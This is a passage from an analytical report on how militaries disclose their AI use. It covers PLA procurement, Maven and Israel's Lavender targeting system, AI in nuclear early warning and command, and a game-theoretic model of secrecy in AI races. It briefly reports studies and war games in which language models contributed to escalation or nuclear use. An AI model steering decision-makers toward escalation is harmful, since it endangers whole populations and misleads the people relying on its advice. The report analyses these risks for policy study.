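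Now suppose that units publish maintenance contracts for 60 percent of the systems they use and, through waste or inertia, for 5 percent of the others. Of the original 100 requests, about 13 would lead to a system in use with a maintenance contract, and about 4 to a contract for a system that nobody uses. Finding a contract would therefore raise the chance that the system is in service from 21 percent to about 13 in 17, or roughly three-quarters. Finding none after a thorough search would lower it to about 10 percent. But if the PLA has taken its records offline, failing to find a contract would leave the estimate near 21 percent.

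Dividing the 2,857 awards in CSET's data by the 9,000 requests would not give the first of these percentages. The PLA may announce that it intends to buy something and later publish a tender for it, in which case one purchase would count as two requests. Some of the award notices from early 2023 are missing, and others may never have been public.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models and deploying them for military purposes. They also concede that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, which is a better description of the evidence. The security company Recorded Future grades its claims more carefully in *Artificial Eyes*. It finds that the PLA has shown "clear interest" in generative AI for intelligence work and has "likely procured" it, and that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry have "very likely" adapted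 language models for such work. The Jamestown Foundation adds that some military trials of DeepSeek and similar models are under way. Together, these sources make it likely that some PLA personnel use language models, mainly in trials and office work, but they do not show how many.

### Four militaries compared

How much the government confirms, and how much outsiders learn only from reporting, differs greatly between the United States, China, Russia and Israel.

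| Country | Officially confirmed | Credibly reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven is in service, and the Pentagon has agreements to use commercial models on classified networks | Claude, inside Maven, suggested and ranked targets in Iran | Current accuracy, and how many targets came from the software |
| China | The PLA has published requests and contracts for AI and paraded autonomous aircraft | Trials of tools built on DeepSeek | Which systems ordinary units use, and how well they work |
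| Russia | Leaders want AI and robotic forces | Some drones in Ukraine select targets on their own | How many there are, and how often they are wrong |
| Israel | Software helps analysts to find and check targets | Lavender marked thousands of people as suspected militants, and officers checked them briefly | True error rates, and how carefully officers checked each name |

The United States confirms the most, partly because Congress has to approve the money, but its announcements still need careful reading. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini. It then announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would follow in early 2026. According to DefenseScoop, staff would be able to use Grok with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. These tools are mostly office software,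 whereas the May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover classified networks, where a model might help plan operations. The Pentagon did not reveal in its announcement of those agreements which model does which task.

One of the few public accuracy figures for Maven comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and less than 30 percent for Maven in snow. The software has changed a lot since then, so these numbers don't describe the version that American forces used against Iran. They do show that the Army had measured the system's performance, and that a system can be in service for years and still be worse than people at a basic task.

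China is unusual because its military publishes thousands of procurement requests while the defence ministry confirms almost nothing. Neither the ministry nor DeepSeek responded when Reuters asked about the military's use of DeepSeek. Outsiders know a good deal about what PLA units want, but much less about what is in service. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so opponents have had little chance to capture its equipment.

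Investigators can say more about what Russia has fielded than about what it plans, because the war in Ukraine gives them a steady supply of wrecked drones. General Gerasimov predicted a fully robotic unit more than a decade ago, and there's no good public evidence that Russia has one. Investigators learn mainly about drones from wreckage, since software that sorts intelligence in a Moscow headquarters leaves none to examine.

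Outsiders know about Israel's military AI mostly through leaks. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew website Local Call on a program called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 as suspects. Early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though an internal check had found that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

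The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In both accounts, the military had a tool that combined data on suspected militants. The accounts differ on whether the software identified who was a militant and on how much checking people did afterwards. The first disagreement may be partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by suspicion does much of what critics mean by identifying militants. The second is about facts. Six officers with direct experience are hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous and may have worked in units with unusually loose practices. A formal rule required independent checks, but busy officers may not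 have followed it.

The 10 percent figure is also uncertain, because it reportedly came from a sample and would depend on whom the military counted as a militant, for example whether it included police officers employed by the Hamas government. If the figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, though not everyone on the list was attacked. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long officers spent on each approval and what they looked at. No outside investigator has published such records.

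## What is known about AI in nuclear command and early warning?

Much of the evidence about AI in conventional forces comes from wrecked drones, procurement notices and leaks. There is very little such evidence about nuclear command systems, because nobody has captured one in battle and governments rarely describe the software inside. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls public information on plans to combine AI with nuclear forces "severely limited". Governments have mostly published promises that people will stay in control. There is also some evidence about related systems, such as those that track missiles.

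### From the sensor to the launch order

American doctrine separates the president's authority over nuclear operations from NC3, the equipment, procedures and people through which he exercises it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by the retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, lists five functions that this authority covers: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them.

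When a satellite detects sudden heat over a foreign missile field, the first task is strategic warning, which means telling a rocket engine from a fire or a reflection and then working out where the rocket is going. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American systems already do part of this automatically, and operators interpret the result. Machine learning could improve the automatic part. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

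Analysts would meanwhile look for other signs of an attack. The heat would look more alarming if the rival's bombers were dispersing and its submarines had left port. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections an analyst might miss.

The leader then confers with advisers. Decision-support software could summarise the evidence, estimate the time left and set out possible responses. Military planners prepare most of those responses in peacetime. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. AI used in this planning could influence a nuclear decision years before the crisis, though planners would have time to check its work. They would have much less time if a mobile launcher moved during the crisis and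 the software had to revise a plan.

A launch order has to reach the crews through networks that the enemy may be jamming or attacking. AI could detect intruders in those networks or find a working route through them. It could also guide the weapon, for example by choosing a path around missile defences.

The whole process has to be quick, because an intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and one from a nearby submarine takes even less time. Some states keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing their missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead explodes. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues find misleading because the missiles would leave before anything had hit the United States. The decision to launch would depend heavily on the warning system, since no explosion would have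 confirmed the attack.

### Old automation and machine learning

Computers have been part of nuclear command since the Cold War. The older systems follow rules that engineers wrote, such as "report an object on this kind of path as a missile". SIPRI describes them as predictable and transparent, and lists early warning, missile guidance and the secure transmission of launch orders among their uses. These systems work poorly in situations their designers did not foresee.

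On 5 October 1960, a new radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent probability. Its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The probability was unreliable because the calculation had left out the Moon. The station corrected the report before anyone told the president. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, recounts the episode in an article for the journal *Survival*, which RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises in Russian.

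Orlando's other main example is the false alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that five American Minuteman missiles were about 20 minutes away. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, so he treated the alarm as false. In Orlando's account he did nothing, but in other accounts he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

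Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on as genuine. This is hard to know, because they might have waited for ground radars to confirm it, and they could also have noticed the small number of missiles. The case does show how a person can use knowledge that the warning system lacks. Oko could count missiles but could not judge whether a sensible attacker would send so few.

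The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still launch if an American strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, Soviet leaders had to switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and could not reach the General Staff, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

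Perimeter was probably less automatic than its nickname suggests, and it used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It may have made Soviet leaders more patient, because they could be sure of retaliating without launching on an uncertain warning. But the officers in the bunker would have had almost no information except what the system gave them.

Machine learning handles variety better than written rules do, but it needs examples. Missile tests provide real data on rocket launches that can be used to train a launch detector. There is no similar supply of data for judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war, because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear exchanges. Su and colleagues note that this lack of data pushes developers towards large language models, which learn from text about the world in general. In several studies and war games, such models contributed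 to escalation or to nuclear use. War games don't reproduce real crises well, but these results are a good reason not to consult a language model about whether to launch.

### Why governments disclose even less here

A government that describes its NC3 helps others attack the system, just as describing its drone software would, but it has more to lose. It may lose some drones if its drone software fails, but it may lose the chance to retaliate if its warning software fails. It also cannot learn from regular combat that a rival has found a weakness in the warning software. American and Chinese experts have discussed the further danger that a third party might break into one side's systems to provoke a war.

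Governments also think ambiguity helps deter attacks. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025, Admiral Richard Correll, who was about to take over US Strategic Command, opposed promising never to use nuclear weapons first. He argued that "calculated ambiguity" was the most effective way to deter nuclear-armed rivals. He also wanted forces that leave rivals unsure whether a weapon is conventional or nuclear.

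Correll's reasoning, though not about AI, would also discourage a government from describing its warning software. A government reveals much less by promising human control, which may be why public statements concentrate on that promise.

The third reason is that the same sensors often serve nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite that can detect an intercontinental missile can also detect a shorter-range one heading for an airbase. China is thought to analyse its early-warning data at joint command posts that also direct conventional forces, according to Su and colleagues. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025, during a conventional war. A government that explained how AI helps it shoot down conventional missiles might therefore reveal how it would detect a nuclear attack.

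This overlap also makes contracts hard to interpret. The Pentagon has been looking at AI for tracking hypersonic and cruise missiles, but a contract for such software does not show whether its output would reach the people who advise the president on a nuclear response.

### The five recognised nuclear powers

The United States has published more about AI in nuclear command and early warning than the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

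American commanders have nonetheless been keen on AI. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. He also stressed the need for a human decision. In March 2025 he told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep it subordinate to human authority.

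Correll sounded more worried in August 2026. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports his warning that adversaries could use AI to speed up targeting and cyberattacks, which would leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. American AI could presumably have the same effect on adversaries.

Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll, speaking at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI as separate current tasks for the Pentagon, so the speech is not evidence that AI is going into NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 interview in War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said work continued on NC3 cybersecurity.

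This and the missile-tracking projects make it fairly likely that machine learning is entering American systems around nuclear command. The Pentagon has not disclosed which NC3 systems contain it, or whether officers would tell the president that a model had helped classify a warning.

**Russia** has no clear official position on AI in nuclear decisions. The best public evidence is a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", and that weapons of such "colossal power" need constant human attention. His use of "currently" means the position could change. He also said that AI technologies for automating some routine operations in his forces had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". This suggests that the Rocket Forces are at least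 introducing AI for some routine work, but he did not specify which operations.

Russia is also reportedly developing an AI control capability for the S-500, an air-defence system meant to counter ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, receiving data on ballistic missile launches can lead to nuclear use, so any software that processes such data could influence that decision. Russia has not disclosed what software it uses to process the data, or how it has modernised Perimeter.

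**China** agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American government has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and points to its new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile forces, has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads land. This would require good early warning, and China is building a network of satellites and several kinds of radar. Su and colleagues find that nobody has directly linked AI to these efforts.

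Still, Chinese engineers have very probably considered it, given the PLA's interest in AI for sensing and decision support elsewhere. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance, warned in January 2025 that the lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems could make people doubt those systems' decisions in an emergency. China has not disclosed whether it uses machine learning to help process its warning data or how far a theatre command can influence the result.

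In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that the commitment does not mention AI. France has since stressed the "human chain of command and control" for autonomous weapons. In January 2025 the French defence ministry's ethics committee called for clear chains of responsibility whatever functions an AI system performs. Its advice covers the French armed forces as a whole and does not identify any AI in French nuclear command.

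Members of the House of Lords asked the British government about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2025 that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate against risks of AI in sensitive applications" was under way, but neither confirmed nor denied that the United Kingdom uses AI in NC3. In its 2022 AI strategy, the ministry had already warned of "machine-speed escalation".

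### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has said a fair amount about who makes its nuclear decisions, but almost nothing about the role of AI in them. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council supplies it with information. Retired officers and Indian researchers have called for human oversight, but the government has not taken a clear position. SIPRI reports plans for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and research on machine learning for radar. Both could help India watch for a nuclear attack, although neither is necessarily part of its nuclear command.

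Pakistan has not disclosed what part, if any, AI plays in its nuclear warning, but in 2024 it endorsed an international document that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see such short decision times as an incentive to use more AI. But a faster computer would not have answered the question, because a missile's flight path does not reveal its type of warhead.

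Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on how AI might help command them. Its open use of AI in air defence and targeting shows technical skill but provides little information about its nuclear forces.

North Korea has not taken a clear position on AI. Its 2022 nuclear law allows pre-emptive use and calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. That wording could equally describe an automated system or standing orders to officers. Outsiders do not know which it means, and the North Korean government may prefer to keep it unclear.

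### What "a human decides" leaves open

A person is usually said to be "in the loop" when a system waits for their approval before acting, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless they stop it. Su and colleagues find that governments use these terms and "human control" without agreeing on what they mean. The US directive on conventional autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a weaker requirement than the country's nuclear promise.

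Even the nuclear promise is unclear. It covers both a decision and the actions critical to "informing" it, but no government has published a list of those actions. They might include choosing which satellite images an analyst sees or writing the summary that the president reads.

In a hypothetical crisis, sensors and intelligence agencies produce 600 reports in an hour. One model selects 15 of them for the duty officers. Another classifies six objects on radar as missiles, with 97 percent confidence. A language model condenses everything into one page. A planning tool then ranks an immediate launch above both a limited launch and waiting. The president reads the page, asks two questions and orders the launch with four minutes left.

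A person gave the order, and another person may have approved each of the earlier steps. But one of the 585 reports that nobody read might have been a notice of a scheduled space launch. The 97 percent might measure how the model did on old test data, in weather unlike tonight's. The tool will tend to rank launching at once first if its designers told it to save as many of their own missiles as possible, and waiting first if they told it to avoid starting a war by mistake. The president would need to know all this to use his own judgement in the four minutes he has.

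Petrov could see that Oko was reporting only five missiles, which made him suspicious. A modern system that combined the same data into "attack under way, high confidence" would have hidden that number, his best clue that the alarm was false.

AI can also weaken the use of independent sensors to confirm an attack, a safeguard that does not depend on human judgement. The United States relies on several such sensors because a satellite and a radar are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the errors are independent, both will report a false attack on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. But if one model interprets both feeds, and half of its false satellite alarms also lead it to misread the radar, both would report a false attack about once in 2,000 days, or every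 five and a half years. Operators would still see two sensors agree and might trust them as much as before.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes such errors harder to catch and is likely to be worse under stress and time pressure. Israeli officers reportedly checked Lavender's names only briefly, even without the pressure of an incoming missile attack. Shanahan would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states have to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

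### How serious is the risk?

No government is known to be handing launch decisions to AI. Shanahan, who is worried about the subject, wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Leaders also have a selfish reason to refuse, since a machine that could launch nuclear weapons would take away their most important power. SIPRI lists unreliable output, exposure to cyberattacks, a lack of good data and inadequate hardware among the factors that may slow AI's adoption.

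Some officials have doubted that AI deserves much of their time. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people who worked on nuclear weapons asked why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems, such as deciding how many weapons the United States needs and how to replace ageing ones.

AI might also make nuclear forces safer. The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 came from older technology, and a system that recognised moonrise or a faulty sensor could have prevented them. Faster processing could also give leaders more time to decide, depending on how the military uses the time saved. If software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to three, a leader could have five more minutes to deliberate, or planners in a country that used to wait could decide that launch on warning had become practical.

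The usual reply is that AI can affect a nuclear decision without having authority to make it. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems adjacent to NC3, such as intelligence sensors and conventional command networks. An error there could pass from one system to the next, and the people who read the final output might not know that AI had shaped it. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about troop movements, and the summary might later appear in a nuclear briefing without any mention of the model.

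*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 essay in The New Republic, argues that the AI used in Iran is now coming to "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy missile before it takes off. The essay bases this on contracts and commanders' remarks. If software predicts that a rival is preparing to launch, leaders may feel pressure to strike first, and the rival may launch early because it expects them to. The danger is plausible, but contracts and remarks are better evidence of interest than of a working system. If Scharre and Depp are right that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon, a rapid change is also less likely.

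Sceptics are mostly right about launch authority, and the people who worry about AI in advice and warning mostly accept this. The two sides still disagree about how often AI in those systems would mislead people, and how often people would notice. The answer depends on error rates, training data and crisis procedures, which governments keep secret. Exercises can help, but Shanahan notes that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so even governments may not know the answer.

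## Does secrecy make the race more dangerous?

A government that cannot see into a rival's military programme has to guess how strong the rival is. Cautious planners guess high, because an overestimate mostly wastes money while an underestimate may lose a war. Suppose two countries have 200 attack drones each, and each thinks the other might have 300. Both build up to 300 to be safe. Each then notices that the other has been building, raises its worst-case estimate to 450 and builds more. If they could have counted each other's drones at the beginning, neither would have had this reason to build more.

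This is the usual argument against secrecy, and it applies easily to AI. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that the pursuit of military AI intensifies the security dilemma because each side fears falling behind. But the argument against secrecy assumes that the truth would be reassuring, and two countries that discover they are almost level may both speed up.

### The missile gap

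The best-known example is the missile gap, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Within weeks the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a special estimate, American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be running on a "crash" basis. In a later internal study, the CIA (1975) dated the start of the controversy to this estimate and found that "an information gap of major proportions" was central to it.

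The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of that gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force projected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast to 36 by the end of the year, while the Air Force's remained higher. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on duty in January 1960 and had deployed two by the end of that year. The United States had fielded its first in September 1959 and was never behind in deployed ICBMs.

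Soviet secrecy made the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers hard to disprove, but it was only one reason for the error. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also blame poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the Soviet tests. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. Some Americans also had reasons to prefer the high estimates. The Air Force, which gave the highest numbers, stood to benefit from a larger American missile programme. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his presidential campaign, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

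Better intelligence eventually settled the matter. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, but that proof came only from a mission in late 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the intelligence estimate of that September, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. One of his four reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which he took as a sign that the Soviet Union had the missiles to back it up.

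Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the true numbers for 1961 at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones. Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their bulky first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model.

By then the fear had affected American policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Khrushchev's bluff had therefore helped to leave the Soviet Union further behind.

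It is less clear how far secrecy caused the build-up. The United States deployed most of those 1,000 missiles after September 1961, by which time its intelligence agencies knew that the Soviet force was small. Programmes under way are hard to stop, and the same estimate projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so officials still had a growing force to worry about. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but that the surge in Soviet missile and space activity had caused it. The agency was defending its own record, but the point is reasonable, because Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if they had known exactly how many missiles the Soviets had.

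The dispute ended because satellites could photograph launch sites. There is no comparable way to check how well a rival's targeting software works.

### A model of a dangerous technology race

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate a mathematical model in which secrecy can make a race either more dangerous or safer. In the model, two states compete to be first with a powerful but risky military technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each starts with a research capability, *x*, which depends on things like its wealth and military budget.

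Each state then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A winner that chose *s* = 0.8 therefore has a 20 percent chance of disaster.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works. A disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins and its technology works, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity. A state hardly minds who wins when η is near 0, but regards the rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when η = 1.

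The better performer does not always win, because research involves luck. The chance that state 1 wins is

P(1 wins) = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance produces victory. Suppose state 1 leads in performance by 0.2. If *m* is 1, it wins 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If *m* is 10, it wins 88 percent of the time, and if *m* is 20, 98 percent. As *m* grows without limit, even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

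Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew whether extra effort would produce a weapon soon, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important fission results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They poured money into the project and later went ahead with the first test even though some of the project's physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

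The model compares three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's. In the second, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call private information, each knows only its own. In the third, public information, each knows both. Most military competition resembles the second.

### Why close rivals cut safety

The mechanism is clearest in a fully decisive race, where the better performer always wins. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2.0, the laggard has 1.7, enmity is 0.9, and both know these values.

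If the leader chooses full safety, its performance is 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. The laggard can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. Winning is then worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.1. The laggard would therefore overtake, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

The leader can stop cutting safety once the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. This happens when the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, here 0.3 / 0.9, or one-third. The laggard could then win only by reducing its own safety to about 0.03, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing. The leader therefore wins the race with a two-in-three chance of disaster.

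Now suppose the laggard's capability is 1.0 instead of 1.7. Even if the leader chooses full safety, the laggard would have to give up all of its own safety to draw level, so it gains nothing by trying, and the leader can be completely safe. Public information therefore reassures rivals when the gap in capability is large but alarms them when it is small.

With private information, a state can only compare its own strength with what is usual. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ (mu), the best choice for a state with capability *x* is a safety level of *x* / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. The leader, with a capability of 2.0, then chooses full safety because it is strong enough to expect to win anyway. The laggard, with 1.7, chooses about 0.89 and loses. The risk of disaster falls to zero, from 67 percent when the two rivals could see each other's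 capabilities.

Secrecy can also make disaster more likely. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.0 and a laggard has 0.05. If they can see each other's capability, the leader knows it has almost no competition and chooses full safety. If they can't, the leader worries that it may be behind and chooses a safety level of about 0.53, which leaves a 47 percent chance of disaster.

To compare the two situations overall, one has to average over all the capabilities the states might have. If these range from 0 to 3 and enmity is 0.9, the risk in a fully decisive race is

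- η/μ − η²/(3μ²) = 0.30 − 0.03 = 27 percent with public information
- (1 + η)²/(3μ²) = 3.61/27 = 13 percent with private information

With these numbers, openness doubles the risk, because the two states are often close, and public information is dangerous whenever they are. Private information is dangerous only when the winner is weak. In a fully decisive race, that means both states are weak, which is less common.

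The next table shows results under different assumptions. The maximum capability matters because a state can gain at most 1 in performance by giving up safety. If capabilities range up to 3, research strength usually decides the race, but if they range only up to 1, cutting safety can make up for almost any weakness in research.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (η) | Risk with public information | Risk with private information | Risk if neither knows any capability |
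|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 63% | 65% | 44% |

In the last row, openness is slightly safer than secrecy. Given the states' choices at an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the riskier option once μ exceeds about 1.44. Emery-Xu and colleagues' general formula for this threshold gives 2.84 instead, apparently because it mistakenly cubes a term that the equations for the two risks would square. The example with μ = 3 is above both values, so the discrepancy does not affect it.

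### When openness is safer

Whether openness or secrecy is riskier can also change when the race is less decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, in which openness is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and secrecy is riskier below that. As *m* approaches zero, the risk disappears in both cases, because no state will accept a chance of disaster for a lead that hardly improves its odds.

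This happens because luck affects the two situations differently. States that know they are close cut back on safety because a small advantage would decide the race. When luck matters more, that advantage is worth less, so they quickly become more careful. States that cannot see each other's progress respond more slowly, because a weak state still suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks to catch up.

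The example is borderline, however, because its maximum capability of 1.44 is almost exactly the threshold for a fully decisive race. As *m* grows very large, both risks therefore approach about 49 percent. The model supports the claim that the better policy depends on the kind of race, but this example does not show that either policy has a large advantage in general.

An earlier model gave stronger support to secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studied teams racing to build the first powerful AI and assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, which is the fully decisive case that Emery-Xu and colleagues later generalised. The paper concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, except when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

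Their model also allows more than two teams. With five teams, capabilities of up to 3 and an enmity of 0.9, its equations give a risk of about 51 percent with public information and 46 percent with private information. Both risks are much higher than with two teams, and the choice between openness and secrecy matters less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser also carries out risky tests, both states invest less in safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. They also report that in a related model by Stafford and others, a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, finds that a laggard with low capability holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. So a wide gap between rivals does not always make a race safe, and it may not do so for the most hostile pairs of states.

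### Does the model describe military AI?

The disaster in this model is an accident with the technology, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and it harms both states equally. Because the disaster is not a war, these percentages do not show whether secrecy makes an attack more likely. Models of ordinary arms races, in which states accumulate existing weapons, usually find that better information about a rival reduces the risk of conflict.

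Historians and political scientists also disagree about how often arms races lead to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, found that rapid arming and war tend to occur together. Later research found no such link for build-ups that were brief or involved nuclear weapons.

Many failures of military AI also differ from the disaster in the model. If targeting software mistakes lorries for missile launchers, the people in the lorries suffer most, and the rival may even benefit. A cyberweapon that spreads out of control is a closer match, since it could damage both countries' networks.

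Armies also adopt hundreds of separate AI systems over many years, so the race has no finishing line, and a competitor can often copy an advance within months. This suggests that no single contest is very decisive, which would favour openness. But if the leading states are nearly level, they may learn from each new disclosure that a little less testing would put them ahead.

The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is, but real leaders can be wrong about this. Hegseth's remark that "speed wins" suggests he believes small leads matter a great deal, and a government that believes this may cut safety even if it is mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can add unnecessary risk.

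Their historical cases give the theory only modest support. They count the missile gap as a race between distant rivals with private information, but the United States wrongly believed it was behind when it was ahead. The states in the model may not know each other's strength, but they always know what strength is typical, and they cannot lie as Khrushchev did. The missile gap also led mainly to a larger arsenal, not an accident. The space race, another of their cases, fits somewhat better. Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project.

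### When ambiguity deters

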